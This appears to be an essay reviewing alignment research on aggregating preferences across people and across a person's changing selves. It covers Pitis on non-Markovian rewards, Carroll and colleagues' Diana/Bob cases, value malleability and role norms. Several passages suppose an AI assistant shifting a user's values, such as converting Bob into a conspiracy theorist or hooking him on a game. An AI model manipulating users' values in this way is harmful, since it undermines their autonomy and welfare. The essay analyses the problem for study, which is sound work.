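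Suppose one policy gives two groups rewards of 4 and 1, and another gives them 2 and 2. The method picks the second policy because its lowest reward is higher. But comparisons don't determine the zero point of either group's reward model, so we can add 3 to all of the second group's rewards and fit their choices equally well. The first policy then gives 4 and 4, the second gives 2 and 5, and the method picks the first. Which group counts as worst off therefore depends on a constant that is set by a convention in the software, not by the data.

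A developer could avoid this by measuring each group's gain over the original language model, since the constant then cancels. The gains would still need a common unit. The result would also depend on how well the original model served each group, much as Nash's bargaining method depends on the disagreement point.

### Combining people with different time preferences

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows that even once each person's weight is settled, the weights may have to change over time.

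His main example has an agent that must choose between work and play at every step. Playing gives a reward of 0.5 on the play objective, which discounts each further step by a factor of 0.5. Working gives 0.3 on the work objective, which discounts by a factor of 0.9. The two objectives could belong to one person, or to two people who share a household robot. If we give them equal weight and add up their values, we get:

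| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table. Each objective discounts at a constant rate, so an agent that followed only one of them would not reverse its plans in the way Strotz described. The reversal happens because the agent adds the two objectives up afresh at each step.

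Pitis proves that this is a general problem. He keeps the assumptions of Harsanyi's theorem, so the combined value must be a weighted sum with fixed weights. He also requires the method to work for any set of individual preferences, take everyone into account, and produce a consistent ranking, meaning that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions match tomorrow's. When people's discount factors differ, no fixed weights meet all these requirements.

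In the example, the agent today counts tomorrow's play at 0.5 of its full value and tomorrow's work at 0.9. To stick to its plan, it must still use these weights tomorrow rather than resetting both to 1. With weights of 0.5 and 0.9, playing once more before working is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, while working straight away is worth 2.70, so the agent works.

In general, each objective's weight must be multiplied by that objective's discount factor at every step. The combined reward for the same action in the same situation then depends on how long the agent has been running and, if discounts vary between situations, on what has happened so far. The standard reward function can't represent this, because it depends only on the present situation, the action and the result. Pitis shows that adding one number per objective to the description of the situation is enough to keep track of the weights.

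The drawback of this consistency is that after ten steps, the work objective has about 357 times the weight of the play objective. If the objectives belong to two people, the more patient one gets nearly all the influence in the long run, simply because they care more about the distant future. The starting weights also determine everything that follows, so a person's later selves have no say, as with initial reward.

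Pitis suggests a compromise called historical discounting, which gradually replaces the old weights with the current ones. A number η (eta) between 0 and 1 sets how slowly this happens. In his test, the agent's idea of play changed over the first ten steps, until it valued only an occasional break.

| η | What the agent does | Value to its first self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 steps, then once every 10 steps | 2.635 |
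| 0.90 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays once every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

With η at 0.90, the first self gets nearly everything it wanted, and later selves still get their breaks. This works because the first self hardly cares about the distant future. It would work less well if Alice, while worried, cared a lot about her health in twenty years.

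The compromise doesn't supply a common scale. Pitis notes that the usual way of combining the preferences of successive generations assumes their values are comparable. His own theorem determines only the ratio between the objectives' weights after each step, not their overall size. A designer could make the weights add up to 1 at every step, or discount the combined value at the rate of the most patient person, and the choice changes how the values of different situations compare. Pitis leaves this choice open as a normative question, and warns researchers not to accept a solution "just because it seems to work".

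## If no comparison is assumed, can learned rewards show what an AI ought to do?

Carroll and colleagues argue that, without comparisons between selves, learned rewards and a model of how people change may not show what an assistant ought to do. Two situations can have the same rewards and the same pattern of change but call for opposite actions, so an assistant that has only this information will get one of them wrong.

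### Diana and her personal trainer

Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on her couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which energises her, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but when she is energised she wants the trainer to nudge her even at times when she is tired, although she knows she won't want it then. Carroll and colleagues give her the same reward values as Bob, whose assistant can turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

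| Self | Reward for doing nothing | Reward for influence |
|---|---|---|
| Tired Diana, natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Energised Diana, influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Many people would still favour nudging Diana and leaving Bob alone. They might say that Diana's energised self is her better self, while Bob's enthusiasm is just a product of what the assistant did to him. The argument then has five steps:

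1. Apart from the names, the two cases have the same situations, actions, transitions and rewards.
2. The assistant ought to nudge Diana and ought to leave Bob alone.
3. Any objective that uses only this structure recommends the same action in both cases.
4. So every such objective recommends the wrong action in at least one case.
5. Learning rewards from real people could produce pairs of cases like this one.

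Step 3 holds because Diana's model becomes Bob's if we change only the names. A formula that doesn't mention the names must therefore rank the actions the same way in both models. Of Carroll and colleagues' eight objectives, only privileged reward can treat Diana and Bob differently, because the designer can choose energised Diana in one case and natural Bob in the other. But the designer has to base that choice on the stories, since the numbers are the same in both models.

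Carroll and colleagues also imagine a single system that starts at random in one of the two cases, and say that any objective must fail in one of them. This is too strong if the objective may refer to particular states. A designer could add a bonus for energising Diana and a penalty for converting Bob, and the system would act correctly in both cases. Carroll and colleagues accept that designers can easily tailor objectives to simple examples. They are more concerned about systems such as social media feeds, where every choice of posts may affect people's hobbies, travel plans or politics. Nobody could list bonuses and penalties for all of these effects in advance, so designers will want a general formula, and the argument applies to general formulas.

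### What comparability would add

Suppose there were a common scale for a person's selves, and that these were the correct values on it:

| Self | Doing nothing | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Tired Diana | 1 | −1 |
| Energised Diana | −20 | 20 |
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −5 | 5 |

Over two steps, nudging Diana earns −1 + 20 = 19 in real-time reward, and leaving her alone earns 2. Converting Bob never earns more than leaving him alone, because influenced Bob gets only 5 from each step with conspiracy theories and natural Bob gets 10 from each step without them. Real-time reward therefore leads the assistant to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone.

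If we can't compare selves, we may rescale each self's values separately. We can multiply tired Diana's values by 55 and subtract 45, multiply energised Diana's by 5, and multiply influenced Bob's by 20. Both cases then have the numbers in Carroll and colleagues' examples, and the difference between them has disappeared.

This would work with almost any starting values. Each self rates only two actions, so we can turn the ratings of any self who prefers inaction into 10 and −100, and those of any self who prefers influence into −100 and 100. Without comparability, the model shows only which action each self prefers, and that pattern is the same for Diana and Bob. Better measurement wouldn't help, because identical numbers could arise even from the "true" reward function for each cognitive state, as Carroll and colleagues point out.

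More actions would provide more information. If the trainer could also send a gentle reminder, tired Diana might find it nearly as good as silence, while natural Bob might find a brief mention of conspiracy theories nearly as bad as a full video. These are comparisons within one self, so rescaling each self's rewards separately wouldn't remove the difference. But other pairs of cases could match in this respect too.

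Comparability makes identical numbers less likely but doesn't rule them out. Influenced Bob might love his theories as much as energised Diana loves her workouts. Even if their values differ on the common scale, their measurements might be the same. Carroll and colleagues chose numbers that seemed plausible as the ratings someone in each state would give every possible step if asked. If Diana and Bob both answer with numbers near the ends of the rating scale, their ratings will look alike whatever they feel.

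### Would a fuller description separate the cases?

The model contains only one situation, two actions and two cognitive states, so it can't represent the facts that exercise is usually healthy and conspiracy theories are usually false. Carroll and colleagues anticipate the objection that a model is defective if it omits anything relevant to what the assistant should do. They reply that including everything relevant will be very hard for designers, and that getting it from people in the form of rewards will be especially hard.

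The objection is right in principle. Most philosophers accept that two situations can't call for different actions unless they also differ in some other way. Complete descriptions of Diana's and Bob's lives would therefore differ somewhere, so the argument can't rule out that some description would be enough. The argument does apply to the much simpler models that designers use.

But adding facts to a model doesn't make an assistant respond to them. Suppose the designer adds a variable that records whether the videos are true. If influenced Bob assigns them a reward of 100 whether or not they are true, real-time reward still favours converting him. The variable matters only if someone's rewards depend on it or if the designer penalises falsehood directly. A designer who adds that penalty has decided, independently of the rewards, that truth matters more than what influenced Bob wants.

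The designer could instead use the rewards Bob would have if he knew the facts. This might solve the problem with the videos, since influenced Bob may want them only because he believes them. But suppose the assistant gets Bob hooked on a phone game that he would have hated before. Bob knows exactly what the game is like, and he now wants to play it all day. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that correcting beliefs doesn't help with a genuine change of values, because neither the old values nor the new ones are better informed.

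### Are the judgements about Diana and Bob right?

Carroll and colleagues' own verdicts don't fully support step 2. They rate leaving Bob alone as desirable, converting him as undesirable, leaving Diana alone as more or less desirable, and nudging her as hard to assess. By these ratings, an objective that leaves both people alone does tolerably well. They assume the opposite verdicts only for the sake of argument. They also warn that nudging Diana may be paternalistic, since she may be right not to want the trainer to bother her.

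It is also doubtful whether tiredness gives Diana a second reward function. Carroll and colleagues model her as having two because current methods can't reliably separate passing bodily states from preferences. If a better method treated tiredness as a fact about her situation, there might be no conflict between selves in her case.

A third doubt is that giving both cases a value of −100 seems wrong, because most of us imagine a nudge as a small annoyance and conversion as a disaster. This objection compares Diana's annoyance with Bob's horror, so someone who rejects such comparisons can't make it. If this difference in size explains why people judge the two cases differently, their judgements already assume that such comparisons can be made.

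We can test whether anything else is involved by making the sizes equal. Suppose Diana has had knee surgery. Exercise hurts, and when she is tired she dreads her trainer's nudges as much as natural Bob would dread the phone game. Once she gets moving, she is as keen on exercise as Bob would be on the game. Many people would still think the trainer is allowed to nudge her but Bob's assistant shouldn't get him hooked, even if every value is correct and on one scale.

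Someone who cares only about total value would disagree, and would say that if Bob's game and Diana's exercise are worth the same to them and have no other effects, the assistant should bring about both. That person would need only comparable rewards, a correct measure of value and a correct way of adding it up over time. Anyone who thinks it also matters how a person came to want something needs to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable, and a common scale for rewards doesn't provide that judgement.

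The surgery adds another difference, because Diana could lose the use of her knee if she doesn't exercise. A defender of richer models could add her knee to the description, and her later selves would presumably care about it. But if tired Diana says she would rather have the bad knee, someone still has to decide how much weight to give her later selves.

### When each self answers the other

A defender of real-time reward could say that natural Bob's −100 is not negative enough. If conversion would spoil the rest of his life, he should rate it lower the longer he has left to live, and low enough that the assistant has no reason to convert him. Carroll and colleagues reply that natural Bob would then be choosing his number in response to influenced Bob's, and influenced Bob could do the same.

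The table shows this exchange over ten steps, and the figures after the first row are my own. Leaving Bob alone always earns 10 × 10 = 100. Constant influence earns natural Bob's value for the first step plus influenced Bob's value for each of the other nine.

| Who has just changed his number | Natural Bob's value for influence | Influenced Bob's value for influence | Total for constant influence | Best policy |
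|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | −100 | 100 | 800 | Convert Bob |
| Natural Bob | −1,000 | 100 | −100 | Leave him alone |
| Influenced Bob | −1,000 | 200 | 800 | Convert Bob |
| Natural Bob | −2,000 | 200 | −200 | Leave him alone |
| Influenced Bob | −2,000 | 300 | 700 | Convert Bob |

Each Bob can always answer the other's number with one large enough to reverse the result, so the process has no stopping point. The final numbers would depend on who spoke last and would not measure how much either Bob had at stake.

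A designer needs influenced Bob's rewards before deciding whether to create him. Carroll and colleagues outline a way to get them, which is to assume that different people can share a cognitive state and fit one reward function to everyone now in that state. Influenced Bob's rewards would then come from existing conspiracy theorists, and natural Bob's from people who can't stand them. Unlike the two Bobs, these groups exist at the same time, and each could exaggerate to influence what the assistant does. Comparing Bob's two selves would also now mean comparing different people.

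A limit on the numbers would stop the exchange. Suppose no self may give a step more than 100 or less than −100, and both Bobs exaggerate to those limits. As with equal ranges, the assistant then leaves Bob alone over any number of steps. But using the same limits for both selves imposes a common scale on them. If both Dianas also exaggerated to the limits, the assistant would never nudge her either, so the rule still wouldn't distinguish her case from Bob's.

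### Preferences about one's own change

Tired Diana might dislike nudges and still want to become more energetic. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model so that reward functions can also score changes from one cognitive state to another. Suppose tired Diana gives −100 to a nudge but 120 to becoming energised. A nudge is then worth 20 to her, compared with 10 for being left alone. Natural Bob might give −50 to becoming a conspiracy theorist, on top of the −100 for the first video. An assistant that follows each person's initial values can now nudge Diana and leave Bob alone without comparing either person's selves.

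This works well when people have such preferences and can report them. It fails if tired Diana doesn't care about having more energy, or if an assistant can change her preferences about changing as easily as her other preferences. Carroll and colleagues cite the economist David George, who argued that we can still judge a person's welfare if her preferences about her preferences change, as long as they don't change together with the preferences they are about. Influenced Bob's two kinds of preferences probably would change together, because once he believes the theories, he will be glad he believes them and will pity his former self.

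Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. Under this division, Diana's wish to stay on the couch when she is tired may be a short-term want that conflicts with a lasting commitment to her health, while the assistant would change something deeper in Bob. A designer could look for evidence of such a commitment, such as whether Diana keeps returning to the same plan over several months. But the designer would still need a reason to give priority to the deeper layer, because a lasting commitment can be bad and a sudden change of values can be an improvement.

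### Which changes are legitimate?

A rule against all influence would avoid these judgements if an assistant could follow it. But even an ordinary conversation seems to be able to change what people say they value. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports an experiment in which people talked with a language model for up to ten minutes. The model acted as a thinking partner and didn't name any values or push in any direction. Afterwards, their reported priorities had moved towards values with a personal focus by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points more than those of a control group whose exposure to AI wasn't interactive. This difference is about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, roughly as large as the effect of interventions designed to change values.

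The effect had faded by the next task, so it isn't evidence of a lasting change. But it was strongest while participants were forming their judgements, and a developer who asks for feedback straight after a conversation would collect it at about the same point. The change in reported priorities could also reflect what people were thinking about rather than new values. Either way, a developer can't assume that the assistant hasn't influenced the person giving feedback.

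Nora Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023) that values can change in legitimate and illegitimate ways. An AI system can therefore go wrong by causing an illegitimate change or by preventing a legitimate one. She proposes judging legitimacy by how values change rather than by whether the new values are good. She considers how far people direct the process themselves and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it.

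This test could distinguish Diana's case from Bob's without comparing any rewards. Diana may have chosen the trainer because she wanted to exercise more, and she can ignore a nudge or delete the app. Bob didn't ask for the videos, and they may make him distrust anyone who could talk him out of them. But these details could be reversed without changing the learned rewards. If Diana's employer installed the trainer and she can't turn it off, while Bob looked for the videos himself and watched them critically, the test supports Bob's assistant more than Diana's.

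The test is less clear for changes that fall between free exploration and coercion. A feed that keeps recommending videos may make someone obsessed with a hobby. She can leave at any time, but the feed affects how likely she is to want to. A designer would have to decide how much freedom to stop is enough, and how to measure it. Ammann presents her account as a starting point and doesn't claim it settles such cases.

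Researchers already apply standards of this kind to real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) counts an assistant as having distorted a user's value judgements if it shifted her values in a way that she doesn't endorse or that conflicts with her authentic values. It treats some shifts as appropriate, since people learn and refine their values through reflection and dialogue. Looking only for shifts that users reject would miss influenced Bob, who endorses his new values completely. The authenticity criterion could cover him, but whoever applies it must decide which of his values are authentic.

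Societies make such decisions in other areas, often controversially. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools try to develop fairness and self-control in children, and that health services try to change people's wish to smoke. In medical ethics, accounts of informed consent distinguish a patient's autonomous preferences from those formed under coercion or illness. None of these practices begins by putting a person's earlier and later values on one scale. They show that influence can be acceptable even when the earlier self objects, at least for children and for people whose illness affects their judgement. Diana is an adult who is only tired, so her trainer has a weaker case for influencing her.

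### The norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles instead of trying to satisfy anyone's preferences. A personal trainer's job includes urging people to do exercises they don't feel like doing, so Diana's trainer may nudge her within limits. An assistant that helps people find information has a duty not to mislead them, so Bob's assistant must not tell him falsehoods. The two systems can act differently even though the rewards are the same, because the designer chose a different standard for each.

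This is easiest to apply when each system has a narrow job. A general assistant may have to act as both a trainer and a news guide, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that it should follow the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant admits when it is unsure what the person values. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision rather than optimising her life for her. It lets her values develop in acceptable ways without manipulating or restricting them, and it may give those values priority over her immediate requests. It also respects other people, and may refuse to help her harm them.

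Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already train systems in roughly this way. When raters compare two answers for helpfulness or harmlessness, they are usually judging how well each answer meets that standard, not which one they would enjoy. The resulting reward model is then an attempt to learn the standard. A rater can call an answer harmful without being made worse off by it, and raters who disagree may be disagreeing about what harm is rather than about whose interests matter more.

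It is harder to say how this would settle Diana's case in detail. A good trainer encourages her without harassing her, but where encouragement becomes harassment depends partly on how much the nudges bother her and how much good they do. If tired Diana says the nudges are unbearable and energised Diana says they are the best thing in her life, the trainer has to weigh the two somehow. The norm can exclude some options, such as lying to her about her health, but leave others open. Carroll and colleagues take some comfort that people often help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of how to trade off a person's selves. Designers might be able to train an assistant on good examples of such help, even if nobody can write down the rule behind them.

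People also disagree about what a good assistant would do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate and agree on its standards, which would avoid adding up their preferences. But some of the methods they suggest still compare people. When people disagree sharply about what is harmful, for example, they mention giving all the weight to whoever dislikes an outcome most, which would require a developer to know whose dislike was strongest.
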